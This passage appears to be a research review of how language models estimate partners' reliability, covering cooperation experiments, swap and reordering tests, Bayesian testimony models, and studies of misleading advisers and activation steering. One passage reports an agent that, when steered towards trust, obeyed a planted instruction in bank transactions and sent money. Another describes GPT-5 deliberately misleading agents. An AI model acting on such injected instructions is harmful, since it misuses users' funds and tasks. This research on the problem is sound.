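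More evidence should improve an estimate of a partner whose behaviour is stable. But Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined as models were given more history in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time with two rounds of history and 10% with 80. GPT-OSS-120B went from 93% to 7% in the same game, yet cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with either one round of history or 80. Some of the 18 declines were very small, such as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in the trust game. All seven models were open and are now well behind the best systems.

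A player who sees only the last two rounds soon stops seeing a defection and can start afresh, but one who sees the last 80 keeps seeing it for a long time, along with every retaliation that followed. Liu and colleagues tested whether this content or the length of the prompt made cooperation decline. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone can't explain the decline.

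A player who estimates how cooperative a partner is would behave like this, since 78 cooperative rounds are strong evidence of a cooperative partner. A player who just copies the most common move in the record would behave the same way. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the invented rounds changed both players' moves. Replacing only the partner's moves, or only the player's own, would be more informative.

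The researchers also paired a player who saw two past rounds with one who saw 80. With Llama-4-Scout, the player who saw two rounds cooperated 32% of the time, and the player who saw 80 cooperated 4% of the time. The player with the longer memory cooperated less even though its partner cooperated more, so a worse partner can't explain its behaviour. Whether it was making a mistake depends on how the partner would have responded to more cooperation. As with opponents in competitive games, a player can't learn this without trying it.

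Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 rounds of history in context, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time in the trust game when it reasoned before choosing, and 100% of the time when it chose immediately. As the history grew from two rounds to 80, words associated with cooperation became 57% less frequent in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, while words associated with suspicion didn't become more common. This is consistent with reasoning that no longer considers how to repair the relationship, although word counts are a crude measure of reasoning. The effect also varied between games. In a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time when it reasoned about 80 rounds of history, but without reasoning it earned exactly what a player who always defects would earn.

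Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. Its cooperation with 80 rounds in view rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may also have learned simply to cooperate. Because the players faced copies of themselves, the experiment can't show whether the trained model would still notice a partner who took advantage of it.

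## Which tests separate reliability tracking from simpler explanations

An assistant that stops checking a partner after a run of correct answers may have estimated the partner's reliability, but several simpler processes would produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one feature of the conversation at a time and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes as it would if the assistant were tracking reliability.

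| Simpler explanation | What the assistant does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| General caution | Checks everyone more or everyone less | Remove the history, or swap the partners' names in it |
| Copying recent outcomes | Checks after a failure and accepts after a success | Keep the number of failures the same and change their order |
| Obeying a label | Follows a remark such as "no need to check D" | Delete the remark and keep the results |
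| Reacting to wording | Responds to words such as "wrong" or "someone said" | Rewrite the results without changing them |
| Recognising a script | Continues a familiar story, such as one about a careless colleague | Move the whole record to an unfamiliar task |

A model could pass all these tests by mapping the record directly to a choice, without estimating anything. To rule that out, researchers would need to intervene on the model's internal estimate.

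Removing the history is the weakest of the tests. Chen used it in the escape game and argues that a model that had only learned that checks use a lot of resources would check less regardless of D's record, whereas the models checked more when D had failed. But a failure could also make an agent more cautious about everyone. The memoryless baseline rules out a fixed level of caution, but not a general caution that depends on how earlier games went.

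### Swapping two records

Swapping the partners' names is a better test of caution, because the number of failures and the length of the text stay the same. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree about a fact. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better one. In separate prompts, they asked the model which source had the better record.

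| Model | Names the better source | Effect of the swap on choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

With a uniform prior, the two records give reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50. If nothing else favours either answer, the better source's answer has an 80% chance of being right, so a Bayesian would always choose it and the swap would have an effect of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol behaved this way. But a model that leaned only slightly towards the better source could also choose it every time, so the score doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol gave the record the right weight. A small effect isn't always a mistake either, because some other feature of a scenario may outweigh the records.

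A model can also name the better source without estimating how reliable it is. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but recovered both exact counts only 54.5% of the time. It never recognised that two records were equal in the main set of scenarios.

The swap at first had an effect of only 1 point on the same model's choices. The effect rose to 26 points when the researchers restated the relevant facts, and to 64 when they also organised the facts into a ledger and added a rule for weighing evidence. A model may therefore fail the swap test because of how the prompt presents the record. But adding the rule makes a success harder to interpret, since the model may just be following an instruction.

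### The same failures in a different order

Two failures in a row sustained more suspicion than two spread apart, so Chen concluded that the models do not behave like an "evidence-counting updater". That conclusion holds only if the updater treats a partner's reliability as fixed.

Suppose a partner is in either a good state, where it fails 5% of the time, or a bad one, where it fails 60% of the time. It switches state with probability 0.1 between games and starts in the bad state with probability 0.1. If b is the probability of the bad state before a game, then afterwards it is

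0.60b / [0.60b + 0.05(1 − b)] after a failure

0.40b / [0.40b + 0.95(1 − b)] after a success

If we call the result b′, the probability before the next game is 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′), which allows for a switch. The table shows b′ after each of six games.

| Failures | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games 1 and 2 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
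| Games 1 and 5 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Adjacent failures raise average suspicion because the second adds to the suspicion created by the first. When the failures are further apart, three successes remove most of that suspicion before the partner fails again. Order effects therefore count against a model that treats the partner's reliability as fixed, but not against Bayesian updating in general.

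This doesn't fully explain Chen's results. After game 6, the partner that failed in game 5 should be under more suspicion than the one that failed in games 1 and 2, yet Chen reports that spread failures had a weaker and shorter-lived effect. The calculation also fits less well over all eleven of Chen's games. If we count only the games that D got right, as Chen did, the average probability of a bad state going into a game is 0.36 for adjacent failures and 0.37 for spread ones, but the share of Sonnet's checks aimed at D was more than twice as high after adjacent failures. These averages depend on assumptions about how often partners change, so a researcher would have to estimate those assumptions for each model before deciding whether it overreacts to clusters.

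An assistant that copies recent outcomes would also be more suspicious after a failure in game 5. A researcher can separate copying from a changing estimate by giving two partners the same last few results but different earlier ones. An assistant that uses only those last results would treat both partners alike.

The latest result can appear before older ones in the text. Zhang and colleagues varied the time of an event and its position in the prompt separately. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 99.8 points with the time of the event and by 0.2 with its position. Qwen3.5-27B's moved by 52 points with time and 44 with position, so it responded strongly to both. Across the full set of scenarios, adding irrelevant text cut Qwen3.5-27B's position effect from 42 to 16 points.

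### Labels, wording and scripts

Chen's agents carried a written summary from game to game, and it could contain a verdict on D as well as the results. Chen replies that recording a partner's history and acting on it is what trust based on history means. This is reasonable if we only want to predict how much an agent will check. But an agent that follows a favorable verdict will keep trusting a partner whose results have turned bad, as long as the verdict stays in the summary. Researchers should therefore run one version that deletes the verdict but keeps the results, and another that keeps the verdict but changes the results.

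The two-step method of Zhou and colleagues can't separate reliability tracking from simpler explanations, because the model writes its own assessment of the other agents and then answers from it. Their experiment shows that the assessment affects the answer, so evidence of reliability tracking has to come from how the model wrote the assessment.

The wording of a claim can change how much it affects a model's answer, even when nobody has a track record. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and asked for the probability of a statement about it. A further sentence, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", made the statement more or less likely. The "Someone said that" version moved the probability less in the expected direction in 14 of 15 model configurations. The difference was statistically reliable in 13, where it ranged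 from 2.0 to 8.9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement was 19.9 points with "Someone said that", compared with 25.3 for the other wording.

Some discount is sensible, since an anonymous speaker may be mistaken. But in Jhang's three original configurations, reporting also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three, this rose from 9% to 12% of cases. Ordinary doubt about a speaker should shrink an update without reversing it. OLMo-2, a small older model, discounted sentences that supported the statement by two-thirds on average but hardly discounted those that weakened it. Applying the same discount to everything an unknown speaker says wouldn't produce this pattern, although some of the sentences may have been less believable than others.

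A researcher could test whether a model is discounting the speaker or reacting to the words "someone said" by keeping those words and varying the speaker's record. If the model tracks reliability, it should treat a claim reported from a speaker who has been right in a hundred earlier cases almost the same as a claim stated directly.

Researchers need to be similarly careful when they change the task. If a model doesn't apply a partner's record to a new subject, as in the village that Guan invented, it may be treating skill at forecasting rivers as weak evidence of knowledge about spirits, perhaps correctly. To test whether the model is following a familiar script, researchers should set both the partner's earlier results and the question in the new task, so that the record is as relevant as before and only the story is unfamiliar.

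### When a claim is evidence about its source

So far, the assistant has learned about its partner from checked answers, but an unchecked answer can also be evidence about the partner. The philosopher Olsson and a co-author observe that surprising information might reduce our trust in its source, while expected information should slightly increase that trust.

Take the partner with eight correct answers out of ten, whose reliability r has the distribution Beta(9,3) and a mean of 0.75. The partner says that a certain bridge is closed, which the assistant had considered 5% likely. Assume that the partner reports correctly with probability r whether the bridge is open or closed. The probability that it would make this claim is then 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95, or 0.275, so the probability that the bridge is closed becomes

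0.75 × 0.05 / 0.275 = 0.136

If the bridge is closed, the partner has one more correct answer and an expected reliability of 10/13. If it is open, the partner has one more error and an expected reliability of 9/13. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.136 × 10/13 + 0.864 × 9/13 = 0.703

The assistant should therefore believe the claim more and the partner less, before anyone has looked at the bridge. The effect on the partner depends on how plausible the claim was:

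| Probability of the claim beforehand | After the partner makes it | Partner's expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

An assistant that only tallies checked claims would keep its estimate of the partner's reliability at 0.75 until somebody checked the claim. After the check, both assistants would reach 10/13 if the claim was correct or 9/13 if it was not, so the researcher has to test them beforehand. With the costs in the earlier example, checking an answer is worthwhile when the estimate is below about 0.71. The assistant that reasons about the claim and the partner together would check the partner's next answer, while the one that keeps a tally would accept it. The difference is easier to detect after three such claims about unrelated matters, when the estimate of the assistant that reasons about both should have fallen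 to 0.62.

The claims must be yes-or-no claims. Suppose instead that a prize is in one of twenty boxes and the partner names box 7. This claim also had only a 5% chance of being true, but a mistaken partner could have named any of the 19 wrong boxes. If mistakes are spread evenly, the probability that the prize is in box 7 rises to 0.75 and the partner's expected reliability stays the same. A model that lost trust in this partner would be reacting to the low prior without accounting for how unlikely a mistaken partner was to name box 7.

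Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two Bayesian accounts of this problem. The bridge calculation follows Olsson's, in which a source can have any reliability from 0, where it is always wrong, to 1, where it is always right. If τ(r) is the distribution over reliabilities and h is the prior probability of the claim, the distribution after the claim is

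τ′(r) ∝ τ(r) × [r × h + (1 − r) × (1 − h)]

In the account of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or says yes at random with probability a. If R is the probability that it is reliable, then after it makes the claim

R′ = h × R / [h × R + (1 − R) × a]

With R and a both 0.5, this source also has a 75% chance of being right, and the probability of its claim about the bridge also rises to 0.14. But R falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and the chance that the source's next answer is right falls to 0.55, compared with 0.70 in Olsson's account. Experimenters therefore have to specify how sources go wrong before they can say how far trust should fall. Bovens and Hartmann's basic version also can't describe the partner with two known errors as partly reliable, because in that version a single error proves that a source is a guesser.

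When there are several sources, it also matters whether they are independent. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a source is independent if its report depends only on the fact it reports, not on the other reports. Agreement between such sources can make an unlikely claim very credible (Bovens and Hartmann, chapter "Testimony", 2003). If two independent partners, each right 75% of the time, both name box 7 out of twenty, the probability that they are right is 0.99. If they agree on one of only two boxes, it is 0.90, because they could more easily have made the same mistake.

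A repeated report from one source deserves much less weight than an independent report. Merdes and colleagues point out that simulations with Olsson's model treat each report as independent even when the same source makes it. An assistant that did this would raise its probability that the bridge is closed from 0.14 to 0.27 when the same partner repeated the report. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B mostly avoids this mistake. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2 points, a second speaker relaying the same observation changed them by 6, and a separate observation changed them by 59.

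Merdes and colleagues argue that neither account solves the basic problem of learning from testimony. An agent has to judge sources partly by what it already believes, so if those beliefs are wrong, it will distrust a source whose correct claims contradict them.

### Judging a source and using the judgement

An assistant that trusts an unreliable source may have misjudged it, or judged it correctly and not used that judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to measure both failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a news outlet had given a different number, and asked again. The outlets varied in popularity and in their existing reliability ratings.

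Models changed their answers by almost the same amount regardless of how reliable the outlet was. When the researchers compared pairs of outlets making the same claim, the more reliable one had the larger effect only 51% to 52% of the time. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability.

In another version, the models rated the outlet before answering again. Their ratings correlated with the existing ones at 0.41, so they knew something about the outlets but misjudged many of them. The changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. Ashkinaze and colleagues overstate the models' failure to apply their ratings by treating the whole gap between 0.46 and 1 as failure, because a sensible model would also consider how sure it was of its first answer and how far the new number was from it. The near-chance result for matched claims is better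 evidence that models hardly used what they knew when they weren't asked for a rating.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their knowledge of the outlets came from training, not from a record in the conversation. The study also illustrates the problem Merdes and colleagues describe. Models made better use of outside information on question sets where their first answers were already more accurate.

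*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found models that could detect a flaw but didn't seem to look for it. In one scenario, four colleagues discuss what share of its customers a company keeps. An analyst disagrees with the others and reports a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. With that many customers, the interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06. Claude Opus 4.5 caught this every time when it reviewed the claim outside the discussion. In the discussion, across three scenarios, impossible statistics pulled its estimate towards the analyst about as strongly as valid ones. It scored 0.67 and 0.68 in the two conditions, on a scale from 0 (siding with the others) to 1 (adopting the analyst's figure).

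The prompt for the isolated claim included a request for a statistical review, so the two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in the number of speakers. Under that prompt, the models also criticised valid claims. In the marketing scenario, they rarely recognised the flaw even in isolation, so they may have trusted the analyst there because they didn't know the claim was flawed.

The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that such prompts produce only blanket scepticism, but their figures suggest that the checklist helped some models distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones. Opus's score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Opus did, however, also become too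 sceptical of valid statistics.

Pradhan and Goley searched the activations of two open models for a judgement of whether the statistics were valid. Probes that worked across scenarios could detect validity when the model saw the claim alone, but they performed close to chance in the four-person discussion. The models may therefore have failed to form a general judgement of the statistics during the discussion, rather than forming one and ignoring it. These probes could still have missed a judgement specific to each scenario.

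In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models act as agents that looked for a safe download, chose between online listings and selected a code change. GPT-5 advised them as they worked, either helping or trying to mislead them. Misleading advice lowered the average success rate by 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

When the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, misleading advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. They conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted it naively. This is plausible, but asking for a rating may have prompted an evaluation that the models wouldn't otherwise have made. The averages also don't show that a model gave bad advice a low rating in the cases where it followed that advice.

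Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness" that evaluates the advised action in a separate prompt, without showing the adviser's message. The rating v updates a score λ for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. After one piece of good advice, the formula gives

λ = 0.5 + v²/4

The agent follows the adviser over its own first choice only if λ exceeds its estimated ability at the task, which was often around 0.7. When a task has a single decision and the score starts afresh, the agent follows the adviser only if the rating is at least 0.89, so the harness will ignore most new advisers. It recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to misleading advice but gave up 17 of the 20 gained from helpful advice, roughly as we would expect if the agent disregarded advice. The harness makes agents safer, but these results are poor evidence that it learns which advisers to trust.

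### Intervening on the estimate

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) steered models' activations to change how much the models relied on other parties. The researchers wrote 2,000 conversations in which a user makes a claim that the assistant can't verify, such as having completed a step or holding a qualification. Each conversation had two helpful replies, one that relied on the claim and one that didn't. For each layer, they learned a vector that made the trusting reply more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. Steering worked in both directions in all six models tested.

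Steering also affected agents. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B read a list of bank transactions that contained a planted instruction to send money. It refused the transfer and finished the user's task when the researchers steered it towards distrust, but sent the money when they steered it towards trust.

This shows that activations can control reliance, but the researchers built the vectors from pairs of replies, not from a partner's record. In the agent tests, they also applied the vectors to every user message and tool output, so the effect is hard to distinguish from general caution. A test of reliability tracking would steer the model's view of only one partner. It would also check whether, without steering, that partner's results move the activations along the same direction.

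### One experiment that combines the tests

Suppose an assistant does arithmetic with two partners, Ada and Ben. Ada got nine of ten answers right but missed the last one. Ben got five of ten right, including the last two. With a uniform prior, the reliability estimates are 0.83 for Ada and 0.50 for Ben. If the assistant discounts older results by the forgetting factor used earlier, 0.9 per answer, Ada's estimate is still above 0.71 and Ben's is below 0.60. So the assistant should accept Ada's next answer and check Ben's, whether or not it thinks a partner's reliability can change.

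The researcher runs this version many times, alternating which partner comes first, and subtracts how often the same model checks each partner without any history. Four further versions change one thing each:

- The names are swapped throughout the record.
- Correct results now read "nothing wrong" and errors read "missed", so the word "wrong" appears more often in Ada's record than in Ben's.
- A summary calls Ben dependable, while the results stay the same.
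- The partners predict which bell will ring on an invented machine, with the same pattern of successes and failures and unfamiliar symbols for the results.

The table shows which partner the assistant should check more often under each explanation.

| Explanation | Original | Names swapped | Results reworded | Ben praised | Invented task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks reliability | Ben | Ada | Ben | Ben | Ben |
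| General caution | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Copies the last outcome | Ada | Ben | Ada | Ada | Ada |
| Obeys labels | Neither | Neither | Neither | Ada | Neither |
| Reacts to the word "wrong" | Ben | Ada | Ada | Ben | Neither |
| Follows a familiar script | Ben | Ada | Ben | Ben | Neither |

A scorekeeper would give the same results as a full Bayesian in all five versions. A test that can separate them has Ada make three unrelated yes-or-no claims that are each 5% likely and that nobody checks. A Bayesian's estimate of her reliability falls from 0.83 to 0.69, low enough that it would start checking her claims, while the scorekeeper's estimate stays at 0.83. The researcher first has to ask the model how likely each claim is, because a model that finds the claims plausible has no reason to lose trust in her.

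If the model passes these tests and its activations are available, the researcher can train a probe for each partner's reliability. Then, leaving the text unchanged, the researcher can replace the part of the activations that represents Ada's reliability with its value from the version with swapped names. If the model uses this estimate of Ada's reliability, it should trust her less in all its choices and reports but treat Ben as before. If it checks both partners more often, the intervention has probably changed its general caution. If nothing changes, the model may be choosing directly from the record or using an estimate that the probe missed.
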